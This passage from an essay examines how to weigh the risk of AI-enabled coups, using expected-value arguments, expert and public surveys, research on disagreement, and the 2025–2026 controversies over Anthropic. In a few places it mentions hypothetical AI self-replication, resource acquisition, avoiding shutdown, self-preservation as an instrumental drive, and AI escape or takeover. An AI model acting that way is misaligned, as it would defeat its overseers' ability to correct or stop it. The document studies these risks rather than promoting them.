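Which figure a government should use depends on when it has to pay for a law. If it pays now, it should use the lower figure, because it pays even if superintelligence never arrives. If the law costs nothing until superintelligence exists, the government should use the probability that applies once it does. If obedience still has a 50 percent chance, that probability is 11.5 percent, and the law passes.

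Estimates can also change greatly without any change in the conditions. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* updates its writer's earlier estimate. He had first combined his probabilities for 11 claims about AI into a risk of about 37.5 percent. He thought this was far too high, so he adjusted it for possible biases and other factors and got 3.38 percent. A year later his figure was 17.42 percent. The decimal places make these estimates look far more precise than they are. If he had used them to judge the safeguard in the example, he would have supported it, then opposed it, then supported it again.

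### The problem of Pascal's mugger

Narayanan and Kapoor say that some arguments about extinction resemble Pascal's wager, the claim that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs anything they would give up on earth. Because the wager involves an infinite reward, one might avoid its conclusion by refusing to calculate with infinities.

A related problem, Pascal's mugging, involves no infinities. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named it in 2007, and Bostrom turned it into a short dialogue in 2009. A mugger asks for your wallet and promises to use magical powers to bring you an enormous reward. You think there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that he is telling the truth, so he raises the offer until it is worth more than a trillion wallets. If you follow expected value, you should give him the wallet. To refuse while still following expected value,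 you would have to believe him less as his promises grew, with your belief shrinking at least as fast as the promises increased, and it is hard to explain why it always should.

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defends expected value even in cases like this. In *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), he argues that for any guaranteed benefit, and any chance above zero, some prize would be large enough to make the gamble better than the guarantee. In one of his examples, a donor can either give to a malaria charity and almost certainly save a life, or fund speculative physics research that has a tiny chance of letting vast numbers of people live happily in the far future. Most people would choose the charity, but Wilkinson thinks that choice is difficult to justify consistently.

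Wilkinson argues in small steps. A 90 percent chance of saving a million people seems better than the certainty of saving one. A gamble with nine-tenths of that chance and a vastly larger prize seems better still. After 270 such steps, the chance is below one in a trillion. If every gamble is better than the one before it, the last must be better than the certainty of saving one person. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to refuse a slightly smaller chance at some step, however much larger the prize is. Wilkinson also argues that people who reject it may have to let their choices depend on events in distant times and places that they can't affect.

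In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton argues that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes, because otherwise they can give up everything they have for gambles that never pay off. His own cutoff is around one in two quadrillion. This lets him dismiss Pascal's mugging, but he also needs a rule for grouping outcomes. The chance that a particular officer seizes power at a particular second with a particular set of machines might be below the cutoff, even if the chance that somebody seizes power someday is high.

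Expected-value reasoning is easier to defend for people who make many bets. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* compares Silicon Valley's fondness for extinction probabilities to venture capital, in which investors back ten extravagant plans because one might succeed. The comparison is unfriendly, but it helps explain why the reasoning might seem more natural in California than elsewhere, since an investor can lose nine bets and still become rich. However, a society that makes enormous sacrifices to avoid one improbable disaster may never get anything in return.

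### How long the future would have to last

The philosopher David Thorstad questions the size of the stakes. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he points out that people who prevent a catastrophe this century save only as much of the future as later catastrophes leave. Suppose each century is worth 100 units and has the same risk, r, of a catastrophe that ends everything of value. If humanity survives this century, it can expect 1/r centuries, including this one, so a catastrophe now is a loss of 100/r units. Removing a tenth of this century's risk then has an expected benefit of

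0.1 × r × (100/r) = 10

The level of risk cancels out of the calculation, so the safeguard is worth 10 units whether the risk is 1 percent per century, which makes the loss 10,000 units, or 23 percent, which makes it about 435. That is still more than the safeguard's cost of 1 unit, though far less than the 2,300 units in the earlier table. People who think every century will be very dangerous should also expect a shorter future, so they can't combine a high risk with an almost unlimited loss.

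The loss reaches 100,000 units only if the danger falls sharply after this century. If the risk then were only 0.1 percent per century, humanity could expect about a thousand more centuries. Thorstad doubts that so many safe centuries would follow a very dangerous one. Davidson similarly expects a short period of danger from coups, after which democracy might be safer than it is now. But a single world power like the one Bostrom described could be what keeps other risks low for 100,000 years, so the calculation might depend on the same concentration of power that the safeguard would prevent.

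Unlike human extinction, which is permanent, a dictatorship might end. If a regime had a 50 percent chance of collapsing each century, it would last two centuries on average. Even if it destroyed everything of value while it lasted, the loss would be 200 units, and the threshold for the safeguard would be 5 percent. If people under its rule kept half of what made their lives good, the loss would be 100 units and the threshold would again be 10 percent. Stead and Hobbs's reasons for thinking that AI could make such rule irreversible therefore affect the value of prevention as much as the probability does.

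### Why 10 percent is not a tiny probability

Wilkinson and Monton would both take a 10 percent chance of an AI-enabled coup seriously. Even Buffon, the eighteenth-century French naturalist who proposed ignoring any chance below 1 in 10,000, would have had to consider a risk a thousand times greater. People insure their houses against much less likely fires. In the example with a loss of 100, anyone who believes the 23 percent estimate can justify the safeguard without counting future generations or using any unusual theory of rational choice. A critic who compares the argument to Pascal's mugging must therefore think the real probability is minute, and has to explain why.

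The probability that one person's work prevents the harm can still be tiny. A safeguard that removes a tenth of a 10 percent risk lowers it by one percentage point, and a researcher who contributes a ten-thousandth of the work lowers it by one in a million. But individual votes and small donations also have tiny effects, and few people consider it irrational to care about them.

Nobody knows how to measure the chance of an AI-enabled coup, but it may still be fairly large. If a reader thinks 0.01 percent and 20 percent are equally likely to be the right figure, the average is about 10 percent. Unreliability alone doesn't justify choosing the lower figure. The reader also needs a reason to think the estimates are too high, such as the selection effects that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

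Bates warns in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that averages mislead when the steps in a forecast are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Suppose there are ten equally likely possibilities, with a 1 percent risk in nine of them and a 91 percent risk in the other. The average is 10 percent, though the risk is never close to that. A government that knew which possibility was true would save its money in nine cases and act urgently in the tenth, so it might do best to spend first on finding out.

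Unreliable estimates matter most for expensive policies. Suppose a halt to AI development cost 50 units and removed 90 percent of the risk of a 100-unit loss. The probability of that loss would have to be above about 56 percent to justify the halt, so only a very confident forecaster could recommend it on these grounds. If an audit for hidden loyalties worked as well as the safeguard in the example for a tenth of the price, the threshold would be only 1 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible. An audit might qualify, since any government that buys military AI would want to know whose orders the system follows.

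## What surveys and studies show about who worries and why people disagree

In surveys, many experts and members of the public say they worry about the power AI could give a few people. But pollsters rarely ask about an AI-enabled coup, and someone who thinks technology companies are too powerful may never have considered whether one could take over a country.

### What experts worry about

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study from late 2025, in which 272 experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then change their answers. The experts chose the three of 24 AI risks they were most concerned would cause harm by 2030, and 23.5 percent included "power centralization." Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8 percent. If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have received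 12.5 percent, but only a handful of votes separated second place from fifth.

The experts also estimated how much damage each risk in their own area of expertise might do. On average, they gave power centralization an 18 percent chance (with a margin of error from about 12 to 25 percent) of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and organizations took no new precautions. The estimate fell to 11 percent if they took cost-effective precautions.

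Davidson's guess for an AI-enabled coup in the United States was only 10 percent over 30 years, but the two figures measure different things. Saeri and colleagues defined power centralization broadly enough to include an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and they counted both a worldwide collapse of democracy and a financial loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophes. An expert who expected AI to enrich a few companies at everyone else's expense could therefore give a high number without believing anyone would seize a state. People who specialize in a danger may also take it more seriously than others do.

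The experts thought precautions would help less against power centralization than against reckless competition among developers. Their estimate for reckless competition fell from about 17 percent to 7 percent with precautions. One expert explained that the companies developing AI are often best placed to benefit from it, so their advantage reinforces itself. Stead and Hobbs similarly argue that concentrated power could be hard to reverse. But the researchers did not tell the experts which precautions to assume, so each expert may have imagined different ones.

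Other surveys have focused on catastrophe in general. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites an autumn 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which roughly 40 percent of AI researchers saw more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome. More than half also thought authoritarian control of populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. AI has improved greatly since then, so their answers are a poor guide to what researchers think now.

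### What the public worries about

An October 2025 study asked Americans about almost exactly the danger that Forethought and 80,000 Hours describe. *What's scaring people about AI?*, an article by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, reports how 403 people recruited online rated 16 possible concerns. One was that a few people, companies or governments might keep advanced AI to themselves and so gain far too much power over everyone else. It came fifth, and the use of AI for authoritarian control came third, after misinformation and scams. The top three scored clearly higher than nearly all the others, but the scores below them were so close that the fifth concern could easily have come eighth.

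These participants rated concerns that someone else had written, and people seem less likely to bring up concentrated power themselves. In June 2026, pollsters for Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters how they felt about AI. According to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, 14 percent called it innovative or helpful, 14 percent called it a bad idea, 5 percent mentioned jobs, and 3 percent mentioned the potential for abuse. Concentrated power was not among the answers Fox News listed.

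Americans are much more willing to say that technology companies are too powerful. In a YouGov survey of around 1,200 adults in July 2026, 71 percent said so and 2 percent said the companies had too little power, according to Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026). Sixty-eight percent wanted government agencies to use existing antitrust laws against them. A new group that campaigns for smaller technology companies was behind the survey, so it had an interest in the result, but a gap of 69 points is too large for a slightly slanted question to explain. When YouGov asked 2,064 adults in May why AI companies encourage people to use AI, big majorities chose giving themselves more power and replacing human workers as top motives, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026).

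These answers are mostly about market concentration and political influence, and people can give them without having a coup in mind. In Axios' *Most Americans are skeptical of Trump's Big Tech ties* (2026), 49 percent of registered voters said President Trump was pursuing a pro-Big Tech agenda in his AI policy. For younger people, power can also mean an employer's power. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* describes focus groups in which young Americans worried that AI was shifting control toward companies and away from workers like them. In *UK Compass*, a British study that included a survey of 2,774 adults, a former teacher in Lancashire said AI was "for those people up there".

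Voters also disagree about whether to fear companies or the government more. In the Fox News poll, 52 percent said that Big Tech was a greater threat to the country's future than big government, and 47 percent said the reverse. In 2019, 35 percent had chosen Big Tech and 58 percent the government. However, Jennifer Huddleston, a technology policy researcher quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, said that recent Gallup data showed more Americans worrying about big government. When opinion is this closely divided, small differences in wording can easily change which answer gets more support. The question also makes people choose one threat, whereas the argument about AI-enabled coups allows that a head of government and an AI company might seize power together.

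Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on September 30 that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents doing so. This question comes closer to separating worry about an AI-enabled coup from worry about an AI takeover. The result suggests that most of the public doesn't think of AI danger mainly as machines turning on people. But people who use AI to do harm include terrorists and swindlers as well as presidents, so the poll doesn't show how many of the 52 percent were thinking about political power.

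### Whether ridicule reflects majority opinion

People who call fears about AI hysterical disagree with most Americans, at least about AI in general. Quinnipiac found that 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reported that 63 percent of respondents in a September 2026 Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk of AI wiping out human society, and that 48 percent favored pausing the development of more advanced models, while 31 percent favored continuing. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) described a poll in which 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly.

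If most people share a worry, it is hard to explain it by the unusual psychology of a few researchers in California. The worry could still be wrong, and fear of AI may have grown after the summer's news about rogue AI agents. But a critic who says the public is frightened for no good reason would need evidence about AI, such as the skeptics' arguments about soldiers and engineers.

People can also tell a survey that they are concerned about AI without caring about it a great deal. In a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First, AI development ranked ahead of immigration and energy security as a concern for the next five years, but only just over a third of people placed it among their top concerns, according to GZERO Media (2026). In the Fox News poll, 79 percent of voters felt that they controlled technology and only 20 percent felt that it controlled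 them, about the same as nearly 30 years ago.

Background is a poor predictor of who worries. Travis M. found that women and people who described themselves as spiritual were slightly more concerned, but twelve characteristics, including these two, age, income and education, together explained only 8 percent of the differences between participants. Poll results on age also conflict. The Los Angeles Times reported more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60, while Fox News found that voters aged 65 and over were the group that had not become less negative about AI since 2023.

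People who worry about one AI problem tend to worry about others. In *Study Report*, a technical account of the same survey, Travis M. calculates that a single general tendency to worry accounted for about half of the variation in answers to the 16 questions. Every pair of concerns was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48. This agrees with the experiments in which reading about extinction did not consistently make people care less about present harms. It also means some people who say they fear concentrated power may mainly feel uneasy about AI in general. That unease could come from an anxious temperament or from a reasonable distrust of the companies behind all 16 problems, and the correlations don't show which.

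### When worried and skeptical people talk to each other

A long conversation should bring people closer together if they disagree about AI mainly because they haven't heard the other side's best arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with 22 people and published the results in 2024. The worried participants were experts on AI or existential risk, and the skeptics were mostly forecasters with excellent records on other subjects. They exchanged arguments and looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

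At the end, the typical worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the typical skeptic put it at 0.12 percent. Neither group had moved much toward the other. One of the best questions for narrowing the gap was whether independent testers would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap, or one percentage point out of roughly twenty.

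Both groups could therefore name evidence that would change their minds, which people who hold a self-sealing theory can't do. But they expected any evidence that could arrive by 2030 to change their views very little. This is a problem for governments that hope the experts will soon agree, because the events most likely to settle the disagreement may be the ones those governments are trying to prevent.

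The groups were much closer when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included other severe outcomes, such as a large fall in population or very low well-being. The skeptics put the chance of such an outcome at 30 percent and the worried group at 40 percent. One explanation is that the skeptics expected powerful AI to arrive later, or to do its damage more slowly. But the question also covered a wider range of outcomes, so timing alone can't account for the narrower gap. The researchers didn't ask participants to forecast an AI-enabled coup.

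### What the two sides disagree about

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied arguments made in interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, a popular show on which many AI researchers and executives have appeared. They used several language models to break each guest's opinions into premises and sort these into definitions, claims about the present, forecasts, causal claims and value judgments. The models also filled in premises that a speaker seemed to take for granted, which they had to do for 76 percent of the conclusions. Two people checked the results for a sample of 30 speakers.

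The analysis produced 1,943 conclusions, 209 of them about existential risk. The models compared optimistic and pessimistic conclusions in pairs and looked for premises that could not both be true. About 82 percent of the 9,182 pairs on existential risk had contradictory conclusions, compared with 37 percent for employment and 26 percent for human relationships. Guests who disagreed about existential risk mostly differed in their forecasts or their beliefs about cause and effect, and seldom disagreed about present facts. Values and definitions mattered more in arguments about AI companions, where guests could agree that a chatbot made people feel less lonely but disagree about whether that was real companionship.

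In one of the researchers' examples, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulation by other AI systems, as spam filters block unwanted email. He also thinks breakthroughs will spread through the industry so quickly that nobody will keep a decisive advantage. Yampolskiy compares guaranteeing AI safety to writing the most complex software ever made and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years.

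LeCun's claim about breakthroughs matters just as much to power concentration. If he is right, no company could get far enough ahead of its rivals to overpower a state. Cotra, however, thinks an intelligence explosion might let a company do so.

The study also gives some reason to doubt that pessimists are simply less rational. Within each topic, optimists and pessimists used a similar mix of premises, and pessimists gave slightly more of them for each conclusion, an average of 5.85 compared with 5.47. But both frightened and complacent people can argue carefully. Koçak and colleagues analyze what guests said, not why they said it, so their results can't confirm or refute a charge of paranoia against any particular speaker.

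Podcast guests are also an unusual group, because a host chose them and they were speaking to an audience. They left their value judgments unstated about 43 percent of the time, more often than any other kind of premise, so the models could more easily miss or misread those judgments. Two people might agree about every forecast and still disagree about what to do because one of them cares more about future generations.

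### Whether skeptics just haven't read enough

Field's survey suggests another explanation, that many AI experts dismiss the risks because they don't know the research on them. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 replied. Only 23 percent knew at least a fair amount about "scalable oversight", the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Of those who did, 15 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 percent of the rest.

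The difference is large but based on few people. If all 111 answered both questions, about 25 were familiar with scalable oversight, and only about four of them trusted the off switch. The survey also doesn't show what caused the difference. Reading about scalable oversight might make people doubt the off switch, or people who already doubt it might be more likely to read about scalable oversight. AI safety researchers do both as part of their work, and most of those in the sample came from an AI safety fellowship. Other connections were weaker. Knowing the term "instrumental convergence" (the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation) had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, so it accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in opinion.

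Field also ran a small experiment that could have separated cause from effect. He randomly gave participants one of four texts, including a summary of the dangers by Stuart Russell, a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Their opinions hardly changed, and the small shift toward concern could have been due to chance. This counts against the idea that skeptics would change their minds if someone explained the argument. But a few minutes of reading is a weak test, and only 87 people got past that part of the survey.

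Research on the general public is also mixed. Travis M. found no relationship between concern and how much people said they knew about AI. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks in it. Knowing how a chatbot works is different from knowing how armies or courts work, and none of these studies measured knowledge of coups.

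Field's respondents tended to fall into two camps. One saw AI as a tool that people can control, thought its risks were overstated and wanted to build AGI sooner. The other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own. He calls these worldviews, but using them to explain the disagreement is nearly circular, because believing that AI will remain a tool already largely means doubting that it could take over. The division is also a poor predictor of opinion about AI-enabled coups, because these require AI to be an obedient tool. One respondent, asked about misconceptions, wrote that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", not evil AI.

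There is better evidence that people disagree because they expect AI to advance at different speeds. Forty-two percent of Field's respondents said AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and this opinion was closely related to their other views. Koçak and colleagues used a completely different method and also found disagreement about forecasts. However, neither study can rule out that people sometimes choose a forecast to fit a conclusion they already hold.

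### Trust and political identity

People's trust in institutions helps predict whether they support restricting AI. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, used a nationally representative American survey from 2023. People who trusted the government more were more likely to support slowing down AI or banning some systems, while people who trusted AI companies more were less likely to. The researchers did not measure fear of concentrated power, and people's existing views on regulation may partly shape whom they trust.

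Trust could matter even more to the argument about coups, although this is conjecture. Someone who trusts the government but not the companies can support putting officials in charge of a chief executive who has too much power, while someone who distrusts the government would see that as a way to help a president seize power. Many Americans distrust both. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and two-thirds of respondents to the CBS News poll doubted that government policy would ensure AI was used appropriately. People who distrust both might agree that power is becoming concentrated and still oppose every proposal to prevent it.

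Political identity has a clearer effect on opinions about government action than on concern itself. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), 65 percent of 1,330 Americans surveyed early that year said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans. In polling cited by the Los Angeles Times, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. But Travis M. found that being conservative or progressive did not predict people's overall concern. Conservatives were a little less worried than progressives about inequality and discrimination, and no different in their worry about concentrated power.

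One reason for the partisan gap may be that people's answers about regulation also reflect their views of the current government. President Trump opposes slowing AI down, so a Republican who says it is moving too fast is disagreeing with him. If a Democratic president took the same position, the gap might shrink or reverse. The polls all come from Trump's presidency, so we can't use them to test this. Some people at both ends of politics also worry about concentrated power. In September 2026 the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, headlined the same event in Washington, where Sanders complained that a handful of the richest people in the world had made virtually all the decisions about AI.

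### What online platforms might add

Field writes that online debate about existential risk has begun to turn tribal, with people calling each other "doomers" and "accelerationists". This is his observation rather than a survey result, since he surveyed researchers and did not measure what people post. It is plausible, though, because sites such as X and Reddit show people posts that others react to, and a joke about paranoid doomers or greedy executives is likely to get a faster reaction than a discussion of who commands a drone.

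Even without such a preference, a few frequent posters could make an unpopular opinion look common. Suppose a forum has 1,000 members, of whom 700 worry about AI and 100 think the worry is ridiculous. If each worried member posts about it once every two months and each scoffer posts ten times a month, the forum gets 350 worried posts and 1,000 scornful ones a month. Someone who judged opinion by the posts would think about three-quarters of the members were scoffers, when only 10 percent are. The reverse could happen on a forum where the worried members post most often.

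These numbers are invented, and it is still conjecture that platforms distort the debate about AI and power in this way. Researchers could test this by surveying a random sample of a site's users and comparing their answers with what those users post and what the site shows them. They could also check whether posts that attack a person's sanity or motives spread further than posts that dispute a premise.

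## 2025 and 2026: the charge that AI warnings are themselves a bid for power

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described AI in a post on X as a "real and mysterious creature". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI czar, replied that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups, according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). Marc Andreessen had made much the same charge against AI executives in general in 2023, and within about a year of Sacks's reply some of the people who most feared AI were making it too.

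### Sacks's accusation and Anthropic's answer

Sacks had made a milder version of the charge in May 2025 on the *All-In* podcast, which he co-hosts. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring article, quotes him as calling loss of control and widespread job losses "legitimate things to worry about". But he thought Anthropic exaggerated them to get headlines, and he suspected an agenda. Evidence could settle the skeptical objection that Anthropic exaggerated. The charge of a hidden motive depends on that objection being right, because without exaggeration there is nothing for an agenda to explain.

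Sacks had some grounds for suspicion. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) reported that Anthropic had called a proposed moratorium on state AI laws "too blunt" and, after the moratorium failed, endorsed a major AI bill in California. Either a wish to burden rivals or a belief that AI was dangerous could explain these actions. Axios raised the question of hypocrisy on both sides, since Sacks and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy technology interests, and Anthropic was raising and spending billions on a technology it said it feared.

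Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week after Sacks's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), which praised Vice President JD Vance's recent comments on AI. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reported that he also described the company's work with federal agencies. These replies may have reassured people who doubted Anthropic's loyalty to the administration, but did little to show whether the company would profit from the rules it supported. According to Nolan's *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (2025), the investor Reid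 Hoffman also defended Anthropic, though his own firm had invested in it.

In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) wrote that, after many years of judging corporate spin, he believed Clark and Amodei were sincere. He also quoted Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who agreed that Anthropic's employees were genuinely worried but thought this made the company hypocritical. In Shapira's view, a company that fears AI and builds it anyway makes it acceptable for anyone to build it.

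### The warnings of 2026

In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 38-page essay in which he wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). According to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he later said that the essay had a whole section on fighting AI-driven tyranny and that it discussed, and strongly opposed, AI companies usurping power. The head of a leading AI company had therefore publicly acknowledged a danger that Forethought had described nine months earlier, including the danger from companies like his own.

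In *Anthropic CEO Warns That the AI Tech He's Creating Could Ravage Human Civilization*, Tangermann responded that AI leaders have a lot to gain from frightening investors, because it makes their product sound powerful enough to solve any problem. This motive explains a general warning about AI's power better than a warning about AI companies, which gives governments a reason to restrain those companies. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the essay shortsighted because it considered only modest gains in AI's abilities. He also blamed the backlash against people who warn about AI mainly on a coordinated effort by powerful economic interests.

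In July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, a phrase Scott Alexander explains as coordinating to slow AI progress. By July 28 it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI and 191 at Google. Since more than half worked outside Anthropic, the statement is hard to explain as one company's strategy, although the leading companies might all benefit if a slowdown preserved their lead. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed, so it wasn't a revolt against management either.

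Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned on September 8. According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Four days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. He committed Anthropic to the first step regardless of what others did. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who had faced each other in court that spring, both endorsed the idea.

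Sacks suspected that Coxon's resignation was part of a campaign. *Follow the Power*, by Amuse on X, argues this in detail. The *Wall Street Journal* published its story 18 minutes before Coxon's first post, so somebody must have briefed the paper beforehand. Three people from groups that work on AI policy or forecasting shared the post within 15 minutes. Two of the groups, Encode AI and the AI Futures Project, had received grant recommendations from a fund associated with Jaan Tallinn, who also led an early investment in Anthropic. When *WIRED* asked Coxon whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he said "No, not yet."

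That last answer matters most, because it shows that Coxon was making a forecast rather than exposing misconduct, and newspapers that treated him as a whistleblower gave his opinion too much weight. The rest of the case is weaker, since people who resign in protest often talk to a journalist first, and campaigners share news that helps their cause. The article concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post. A plot to help Anthropic would also be strange, because Coxon accused the company of endangering everyone. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, one of the three who shared his post, was soon publicly criticizing Anthropic's lobbying.

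In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups were promoting the attacks on people who warn about AI. He accepts that well-funded groups also spread the warnings and that any powerful interest deserves skepticism. Readers who judge claims by who paid for them could dismiss both sides without learning whether AI is dangerous.

### Who would be in charge?

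The Dossier, a newsletter hostile to AI regulation, accuses the people it calls "AI Doomers" of wanting control of AI for themselves. It divides them into activists who would halt development or restrict it to a few approved developers, and companies such as Anthropic that say the danger is manageable if careful people like them are in charge. But it also says that most of them are sincere and that no secret conspiracy is involved. Evidence of sincerity therefore doesn't refute this version of the charge, since someone who truly believes in an emergency and trusts only their friends to handle it might be especially reluctant to give up power.

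A later essay in The Dossier gives examples. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed an international agreement that would gather AI chips in declared facilities, monitor their use and restrict some research. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, has proposed an international consortium that would run the world's only project to build artificial general intelligence. Both proposals would create extremely powerful institutions, and a consortium with no competitors would have much in common with the singleton that Nick Bostrom described in 2005. The newsletter doesn't show that the campaigners would run such institutions themselves, or explain how its preferred remedy, freely available AI models, would stop a government or company with far more chips than anyone else.

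The British magazine Prospect, whose politics are very different, also thinks the warnings give AI insiders too much influence. It argues that the industry has set the terms of debate by encouraging the myth of brilliant men who create technologies other people can't understand. Coxon's and Evan Hubinger's claims were years old, yet journalists assumed that people who build AI must know best. The linguist Emily Bender told the magazine that countering the power of technology companies takes many kinds of expertise. The complaint is sensible, particularly when applied to power concentration, which depends on armies and courts as much as on AI.

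Prospect combines this complaint with the view that fear of human extinction distracts from present harms, but a reader can accept one without the other. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, wants companies to stop training advanced models immediately. When Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, warned in November that people might lose control of superintelligence, Fithian said it was time to stop taking cues from the AI industry and let democratic government set the agenda, according to Common Dreams. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein replied to Wang that superintelligence isn't coming and that the risk came from "technofascists". Both wanted executives to get less attention, though Fithian thinks the technology could be catastrophic and Prescod-Weinstein thinks its owners are the problem.

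### The MisAnthropic Statement

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories object that Anthropic is racing to build self-improving AI first, despite its own warnings that such AI might escape control or concentrate power in a few hands. They accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". They reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

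This group had organized the 2023 statement on extinction, which Amodei signed. Its new accusation closely resembled the one Sacks had made a year earlier, except that Sacks thought the company exaggerated the danger, while many of the signatories thought the company was adding to it.

The evidence for the individual claims is uneven, but the claim that Anthropic is racing to build self-improving AI has good support. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the company, in its filing for the share sale, described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of its model Claude helps to build the next. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, one of the signatories, told The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) that the company warned of extinction in public while boasting of this advantage to investors.

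Anthropic did also weaken a pledge in February, when it removed a commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures were inadequate. The signatories say it did this "quietly", which is doubtful because the press covered the change. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said at the time that the company was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself.

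The lobbying claim is harder to judge. The Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York, whereas Sacks had accused the company of causing too much state regulation. Both accusations could be partly right if Anthropic supports moderate laws and resists stricter ones, roughly as it did with SB 1047. The statement gives no examples, and "amass power" could mean anything from gaining a large market share to seizing government.

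This vagueness helped the statement attract signatories who agree about little else. Émile Torres, a leading critic of the movement to accelerate AI, signed it alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded that movement. So did Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone, and Steven Pinker, who has long been skeptical of such fears. *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic* (Dellinger, 2026) points out that some signatories have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors. Verdon worries that Anthropic will use regulation to restrict others and, without public evidence, has accused it of engineering the removal of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

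But the list also includes mathematicians, novelists and philosophers with no obvious stake in a rival AI company, so self-interest can't easily explain the statement as a whole. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said several safety groups agreed with it privately but feared losing relationships or funding if they signed. If so, Anthropic's influence over its critics is a modest example of the power they were complaining about. Outsiders can't check his claim without knowing which groups he meant.

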